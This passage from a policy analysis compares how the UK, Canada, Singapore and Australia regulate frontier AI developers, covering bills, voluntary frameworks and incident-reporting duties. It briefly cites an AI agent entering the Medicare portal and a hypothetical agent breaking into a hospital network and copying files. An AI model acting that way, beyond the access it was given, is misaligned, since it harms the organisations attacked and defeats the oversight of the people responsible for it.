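Britain would do best to combine the two. It could agree with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Norway by the spring on a common incident form, a reporting deadline and a minimum standard of access for testers, and have the institutes try them out on the next few releases. AISI would contribute the access, and Singapore its experience of writing tests that other countries can run. The UK could then take the results to Manchester and ask the rest of the G20 to join a system that already works. If the US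 refused, the five countries would still have a shared reporting system, and Australia would have a better chance of hearing about the next breach from a partner in under 84 days.

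## Deciding whether to bind developers by law

Even if the UK and its partners agree on a common incident form and a minimum standard of access for testers, developers will be free to ignore both unless a law requires them to comply. By December 2026, none of the four countries had passed such a law for frontier AI. Canada had drafted a general AI act that never passed, and Australia had dropped its proposal for mandatory rules. The UK had repeatedly postponed the bill it had promised, while Singapore had preferred from the start not to legislate.

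### The options

Governments have four main ways of dealing with cases such as a bank's AI model turning down loan applicants from certain neighbourhoods for no good reason, or a developer releasing a model that can break into company networks.

A single AI statute can put duties on companies that use AI for sensitive decisions such as lending, and separate duties on the developers of general-purpose models, as the EU's AI Act does. This keeps the rules in one place, but a law this broad takes years to write, and parts of it may be out of date before they apply. Other governments can copy the text, and foreign companies pay attention if the law applies to a large market. A medium-sized country has less of this influence and may still antagonise the US government, which has already quarrelled with Britain over its online safety rules.

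A narrower law would place duties only on frontier developers, perhaps a dozen companies. It would not help the loan applicants, but it could require the other developer to test its model and report incidents. This option is closest to the measures in the Call for Control and the proposed Manchester Compact, so a government with such a law could bring its own text to the negotiations.

Regulators can also apply existing law. This works fairly well for the bank, which has a financial regulator and must obey equality law, but badly for the hacking model, because no regulator is responsible for a model until somebody uses it in a regulated business. The approach is also hard to explain abroad, since a foreign official asking about British AI rules may need to speak to a dozen bodies.

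Voluntary guidance is the quickest option to write and revise. Small countries can spread it easily, as Singapore has done in ASEAN. But it gives partner governments little assurance, because a company can stop following the guidance when a rival gains an advantage by ignoring it.

### The UK's promised bill

Sunak's government left AI regulation to existing regulators. Its March 2023 white paper set out five principles for them to apply in their own fields, at first without any new legal duty to do so: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge decisions and get redress. In May 2024, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* endorsed this approach.

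Labour won the election that July after promising binding regulation of the few companies that build the most powerful models. The new government repeated the aim in its first legislative programme but did not include a bill. In November 2024 Kyle said he would legislate within a year to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. By June 2025 he was planning a broader bill that would also deal with copyright, for a later session of Parliament. By December 2026 the government had not introduced either version.

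The UK's AI bill was delayed partly because Donald Trump's return to the White House made it diplomatically harder to regulate American companies. Artists and AI companies were also in dispute over whether developers could train models on copyrighted work without permission, and a bill that touched copyright would have brought that dispute into Parliament. As the bill grew broader, more people had reason to oppose part of it.

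Pressure for a law grew in September 2026. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that members of the House of Lords wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. Such a power could stop a system running in a British data centre but not one running in Virginia.

A week later, a committee of MPs and peers called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes many laws that may already apply to AI, with no single body coordinating them. The committee objects mainly to developers passing legal responsibility on to their customers. For example, an employer might buy a system that flags workers for disciplinary action and then be liable for mistakes it could not have found. The committee wants responsibility to fall on whoever is best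 able to prevent the harm.

Its 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for developers and a ban on systems that claim to infer people's emotions, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. The government had two months to reply but had not done so by 17 November, three days after the deadline.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) followed on 18 November and deals more directly with frontier models. The cross-party committee of MPs found ten gaps in the British framework. Some arise before release. The UK has not defined which risks are acceptable, cannot demand access to a model or evidence that it is safe, and has too few controls on how developers use models internally. Other gaps concern measures after release, including compulsory incident reporting, a power to halt deployment,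 compensation for victims and protection for whistleblowers. The committee also wants stronger safeguards before a developer publishes an open-weight model.

The two committees want different laws. The human rights committee is mainly worried about the loan applicants, and the business committee is mainly worried about the hacking model. A bill that satisfied both would be very long, and ministers have already delayed one bill as it grew. It would be better to pass a short bill on frontier AI first. Parliament could pass a duty to report incidents fairly quickly. The complaint about liability is valid, but addressing it will take careful work on contracts and each sector's rules.

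### Narayan's case against a bill

Narayan, the AI minister, has not ruled out legislation. On 23 September he told Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). He sounded less interested at the Labour Party conference soon afterwards, where he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026).

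He said Britain had, in effect, already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. His reasons were that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

Lawyers whom Breese consulted doubted the copyright argument. John Buyers of the law firm CMS thought Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer may train a model on its own material or on material it has licensed. If it uses other people's work without permission, the owners can sue, but the developer has probably not committed a crime. Licensing enough text for a frontier model would be difficult and expensive, but a company with enough money may overcome this commercial obstacle.

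Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing pointed to the nearest British test case, in which the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI for copying its photographs to train an image generator. Getty dropped that part of its claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. A developer can therefore avoid such a claim by training abroad, as nearly all frontier developers already do.

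Even if Narayan were right about the law, there would still be a case for a bill. The models that worry AISI come from the United States and China, and British people and companies can use them even if training them in Britain would have been unlawful. Besides, copyright law protects authors and photographers, but does not require a developer to test a model for hacking skills or to tell anyone when an agent goes wrong.

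His more general point is stronger. Ministers can spend two years on a law that names the wrong risks, and a government can do a lot without one. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) described two pilot programmes in which officials used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 weaknesses in the software of 18 departments. He also announced plans for how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. These measures needed no new powers, and they protect people against models from any country. But Narayan also wrote that Britain could not rely solely on the companies to assess their own risks, which is the usual argument for a law.

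### What the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill reaches

The UK has one relevant bill before Parliament, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, it also extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The largest fines would be £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

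The original Bill hardly affected AI developers. A hospital would have had to report an attack on its network whether a person or an AI model carried it out, but the model's developer would not.

A government amendment would partly change this. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that ministers tabled it on 19 October to help the government understand AI security incidents and prevent repeats. Detailed regulations and a consultation with industry would come later. Smith (2026) is more critical in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. If an energy company or data centre uses an AI model, the model's developer could fall within the Bill as a critical supplier, wherever it is based. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems or require it to test its models, and punish it for refusing.

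Smith objects that ministers introduced such a broad power so late that Parliament would have little chance to examine it. The complaint is fair, because the government had failed for more than two years to produce a bill on this subject and then added provisions on it to a bill about something else. The power's effect will depend largely on the regulations, which Parliament normally cannot amend.

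The amendment is still far from a frontier AI law. It applies through the services that use a model, so it might not cover a developer with no customers among essential services. It deals with cyber security and AI incidents, so it would not cover a model that helps somebody with a pathogen or a system that discriminates against job applicants. Surprisingly, the Bill also leaves out some government services, including the Department for Work and Pensions, which attackers disrupted in November. Ministers have promised only a further amendment committing them to review whether such services should be covered.

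According to Telecompaper, the Bill would also restrict international information sharing to the Five Eyes, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Canada and Australia could therefore receive what British regulators learn from an AI incident, but Singapore could not. This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 memorandum, in which Britain and Singapore agreed to exchange information on AI safety. Parliament could fix this by letting ministers add trusted countries to the list.

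### Canada's lost act

Canada came closest of the four to a general AI law. In June 2022 Champagne introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger bill on privacy. It would have applied to "high-impact" AI systems in commercial use. Whoever was responsible for such a system would have had to:

- assess the risks of harm and biased results, and reduce them
- monitor whether the safeguards worked, and keep records
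- publish a plain description of the system
- tell the minister if the system caused serious harm or was likely to

The minister could have ordered an audit, or ordered a company to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. Breaking the main duties could have cost a company up to C$10 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue. For the worst offences, such as knowingly releasing a system likely to cause serious harm, the limit would have been C$25 million or 5 per cent.

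The original text left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, so companies could not tell whether the act would apply to them. In late 2023, after ChatGPT had changed the debate, Champagne proposed a list of high-impact uses and separate duties for general-purpose systems. Critics also disliked that the commissioner enforcing the act would have worked inside Champagne's ministry, which was also promoting the AI industry. Federal departments would have been exempt.

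The act lapsed on 6 January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced his resignation as prime minister and suspended Parliament, which ended all unfinished government bills. By then, a Commons committee had been stuck on the larger bill for months, and many of the act's critics wanted ministers to start again. Carney's government, which took office that spring, did not revive it. Solomon, the new AI minister, put more emphasis on getting companies to use AI and wanted lighter, more targeted rules.

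Softer measures have taken its place. Companies can sign the voluntary code of September 2023, which covers the safety, fairness, transparency and human oversight of advanced generative systems. The institute funds research, and the national strategy of June 2026 focuses on investment, skills and adoption. Privacy, consumer and human rights law still apply, and Québec has its own rules on automated decisions. Since 2020, federal departments have had to assess the effects of their own automated decisions, a stricter requirement than Canada places on frontier developers.

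Even a perfect act would have been hard to enforce abroad. But Canada gave up a useful duty to tell the minister about serious harm, which its officials had been working on since 2022. Australia began to consider roughly the same duty after the Medicare breach.

### Singapore's frameworks and narrow laws

Singapore published its first Model AI Governance Framework in 2019, mainly for companies that used AI to make decisions about customers. A second framework, for generative AI, followed in May 2024 and covers nine subjects, from training data to incident reporting. Both are voluntary, as is AI Verify.

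IMDA published a third framework, for AI agents, in January 2026. It advises companies to limit what an agent can do before switching it on, make particular people responsible for it, build in technical controls, and teach users how to work with it. For example, a company whose agent pays suppliers might let it prepare every payment but require a person to approve those above a certain amount. The agent would have its own identity on the network so that staff could trace its actions. The advice is sensible, but no one was obliged to follow it, including OpenAI, whose agent entered the Medicare portal five months later.

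Alongside the guidance, Singapore passes laws against particular harms. An October 2024 law bans realistic fake footage of candidates during elections. A November 2025 law created a commission that can order platforms to remove abusive material, including intimate deepfakes. The data protection law allows fines of up to 10 per cent of a large company's turnover in Singapore. None of these laws depends on how a model works, so Parliament does not have to rewrite them when the technology changes.

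Singapore has also used the law to encourage developers. Its Copyright Act of 2021 lets companies copy works for computational analysis, including for commercial purposes, if they have lawful access to them. A developer could therefore do in Singapore much of what Narayan believes is illegal in Britain.

Officials prefer this mix partly because Singapore is small. With about six million people, it can't expect American developers to redesign a model for it, but it can attract their offices and work with them on testing. Guidance is also easy to correct, because IMDA can revise a framework after a few months of comments, and companies that try it report which parts fail. When Singapore does legislate, the harm is usually well understood and the law can be enforced against someone in the country.

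This pattern doesn't suit frontier risks. A government can ban the worst deepfakes after they appear, but it can't sensibly wait for somebody to use a model in a biological attack before it acts. Singapore signed the Call for Control, which demands mandatory testing. That suggests its leaders see the difference, but they have not required such testing by law at home.

### Australia's guardrails

In September 2024 Husic proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. They would also have applied to general-purpose models, because nobody can predict all the uses of such a model. Developers and the companies using their systems would have had to:

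1. take responsibility for compliance, with a published process
2. manage risks
3. protect systems and check the quality and origin of data
4. test models before use and monitor them afterwards
5. keep people able to intervene
6. tell users when they are dealing with AI or its output
7. let people challenge decisions that affect them
8. share information with others in the supply chain
9. keep records that outsiders can check
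10. carry out a formal assessment showing that they comply

Husic asked whether Australia should add these duties to existing laws one by one, pass a framework law to amend those laws together, or pass a single AI act. He lost his ministerial post in May 2025, before the government had chosen an option, and later argued for an economy-wide law as a backbencher. In August, the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had checked whether existing laws left gaps.

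Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped the proposed guardrails as a separate set of rules. The government would instead rely on existing law, strengthen it where necessary, and ask the new AI safety institute to look for gaps. Many Australian laws already apply to AI. Consumer law forbids a company to mislead customers about its chatbot, and discrimination law applies to an employer whether a manager or a model rejects the applicant. The guardrails would also have imposed a lot of paperwork on companies with fairly ordinary systems.

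Australia's decision not to legislate the guardrails looked less wise by the following September. Australian law did not clearly entitle the government to prompt notice of the Medicare breach, and the institute that was supposed to find such gaps had barely opened. The guardrails might not have helped much, since they mainly covered products people use rather than a developer's internal tests. A rule on incident reporting would have been more useful than most of the ten guardrails.

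Australia has since begun to change course by agreeing to consider compulsory incident reporting. The likely result is a short law on dangerous incidents, much narrower than Husic's proposal. It could make Australia the first of the four countries to bind frontier developers directly.

### One model in four countries

The table lists the main legal duties that the developer of a closed American model with strong hacking skills, like GPT-6.2 Astra, would owe in December 2026. In this example, the developer trains the model in the United States and releases it in all four countries on the same day, as a chatbot for the public and a service for businesses.

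| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| UK | No duty to notify the government or test for dangerous skills. Data protection law requires an assessment of high-risk uses of personal data. | Report a personal data breach within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. Online safety duties apply if the chatbot searches the web or lets users share content. |
| Canada | No duty to notify or test. Privacy law limits how the company may collect and use personal data. Québec requires a privacy assessment for many new systems. | Report a data breach that creates a real risk of significant harm, as soon as feasible. |
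| Singapore | No duty to notify or test. The company needs consent or a legal exception to use personal data. | Report a serious data breach within three days of establishing that it is serious. Obey orders to remove banned content. |
| Australia | No duty to notify or test for dangerous skills. Online safety codes require measures to protect children from harmful chatbot content. | Report a serious data breach as soon as practicable, with up to 30 days to assess a suspected one. Keep to the online safety codes. |

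The first column is nearly the same in all four countries, although their policies are very different. The developer may have signed the Seoul commitments, but nobody can sue it for breaking them. It may also give AISI early access, but AISI has no power to require this.

Now suppose that a month after the release, an agent running on the model breaks into a hospital network and copies technical files that contain no personal data. In Singapore, a hospital that runs a critical system must tell the Cyber Security Agency within hours. A British hospital would have 24 hours under the new Bill if the incident was serious. The developer, whose records show what the agent did and where else it went, has no specific duty to report in any of the four countries. Privacy law doesn't require a report either, because the agent took no personal data. Criminal law on hacking usually requires intent, which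 is hard to show if nobody told the agent to break in.

If the same agent seriously disrupted a hospital in France, the developer would probably have to report it to the European Commission, since the EU's AI Act requires incident reports from developers of the most capable models. The other countries might then benefit from the EU's law, but only if the Commission warned them, so relying on it would be a poor plan for Singapore or Australia.

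### The main arguments about a law

Supporters of legislation argue that voluntary promises are weakest when they matter most, because a developer that is losing to a rival has a strong incentive to shorten its safety tests. A law would bind both companies. It would also settle who decides which risks society accepts. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that this should be the government, which is answerable to Parliament.

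The committee adds the economic argument that people will not use AI they do not trust. Narayan seems to agree that trust matters. He told a UK parliamentary committee that Britain could capture the benefits of AI only if people adopted it with trust. A law on frontier testing may not produce that trust, because most people choose a chatbot for its usefulness and may never hear about the rules behind it.

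Opponents worry that developers will delay or avoid a small market. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11 per cent in the EU. Delays can do harm, because defenders need the newest models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers find them. But the UK had no frontier AI law when the British delays occurred, so other rules or commercial decisions must have caused them. Even if the AI Act caused the whole difference between the UK and the EU, which is unlikely, it would have delayed or prevented only about four releases in every hundred. That seems acceptable in return for compulsory testing and incident reports.

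The speed of AI development is a more serious objection. Canada wrote its act before ChatGPT and had to add general-purpose models later. A law that defined dangerous models by the computing power used to train them could soon miss efficient ones. Parliament can reduce this problem by putting lasting duties, such as reporting serious incidents, in the statute and letting a regulator update the technical thresholds. But this gives the regulator a lot of discretion, so Smith's complaint about weak scrutiny would apply to the AI law too.

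Business Quarter reports that the British government will put international agreement before dedicated legislation. This order has some merit. Developers would rather meet one standard than four, and Britain might have to rewrite an early law to match a later agreement. Burnham is also trying to persuade the US to join, and a British statute that bound American companies could harm the talks before they began.

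But a G20 compact would not be binding, so Britain would still need a law to make developers comply with it, and waiting for the compact would only delay that law. Passing a law can take years. The government announced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in July 2024 and introduced it in November 2025, but Parliament had still not passed it by 30 November 2026, more than 28 months after the announcement. At that pace, an AI bill announced just after the Manchester summit would not pass before the spring of 2030, after the next general election. Ministers could avoid most of this delay by publishing a draft bill in 2027 and adjusting it once the G20 has agreed on a text.

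### Can a country without a law ask others for rules?

The history of the past three years only partly supports the charge, which Burnham's critics could make, that Britain is hypocritical to ask the world for rules it has not adopted. *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) reported pressure on the government over a related inconsistency, its absence from the Call for Control.

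A country evidently does not need an AI law to be a useful host or to write guidance that others use. Britain had none when it brought the US and China together at Bletchley, or when AISI became the coordinator of the Network. Singapore also had none when it led work on the ASEAN guide and hosted Chinese and Western researchers. The EU has the most complete AI law in the world, yet neither the US nor China has adopted its approach.

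Expertise and connections have counted for more. According to *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026), AISI was the only body outside the US to get early access to the Mythos models, and British influence on AI governance rests on AISI's work. When Burnham made his case to the UN, he stressed Britain's relationships, describing the country as America's closest ally, with deep ties to the EU and working relations with China, India and Brazil (Hits Radio, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*).

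The same charge applies to the other three governments, perhaps more strongly. Australia, Canada and Singapore signed a call for mandatory testing before deployment, but none of them requires the developer in the example above to do it. Britain left "mandatory" out of its four guardrails, so it has at least avoided demanding abroad what it does not require at home. There is also no obvious model for any of them to adopt. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, quotes the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, as saying that no country's AI law is yet fit for purpose.

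The criticism becomes much stronger once the talks turn to specific promises. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that developers should report incidents rapidly and that independent experts might work inside their laboratories, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Another government could reasonably ask how Britain would make Google DeepMind, which is based in London, accept either. At present Britain could only request it. Byrne raised a related difficulty in the same session, complaining that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about its use of AI. Burnham replied that people in the companies wanted governments to intervene, which is encouraging but gives an evaluator no right to publish.

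A domestic law can also show that a rule is workable. The United States banned most aerosols containing ozone-destroying chemicals in 1978, nine years before governments agreed to phase out those chemicals under the Montreal Protocol. American negotiators could point to an industry that had survived the ban, and American companies had less reason to oppose a rule that would also bind their foreign competitors. A British or Australian law requiring developers to report AI incidents could do something similar on a smaller scale. After a year, negotiators would know how many incidents developers reported, how much the reports cost and whether a 72-hour deadline was realistic.

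Without a law, Britain can therefore credibly start the talks but would find it much harder to finish them. Before leaders meet in Manchester, it should at least have passed the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with the AI amendment and published a draft of the frontier duties. If Australia has a reporting law in force by then and Britain has done neither, other governments may reasonably ask Australia to draft the compact's reporting section.
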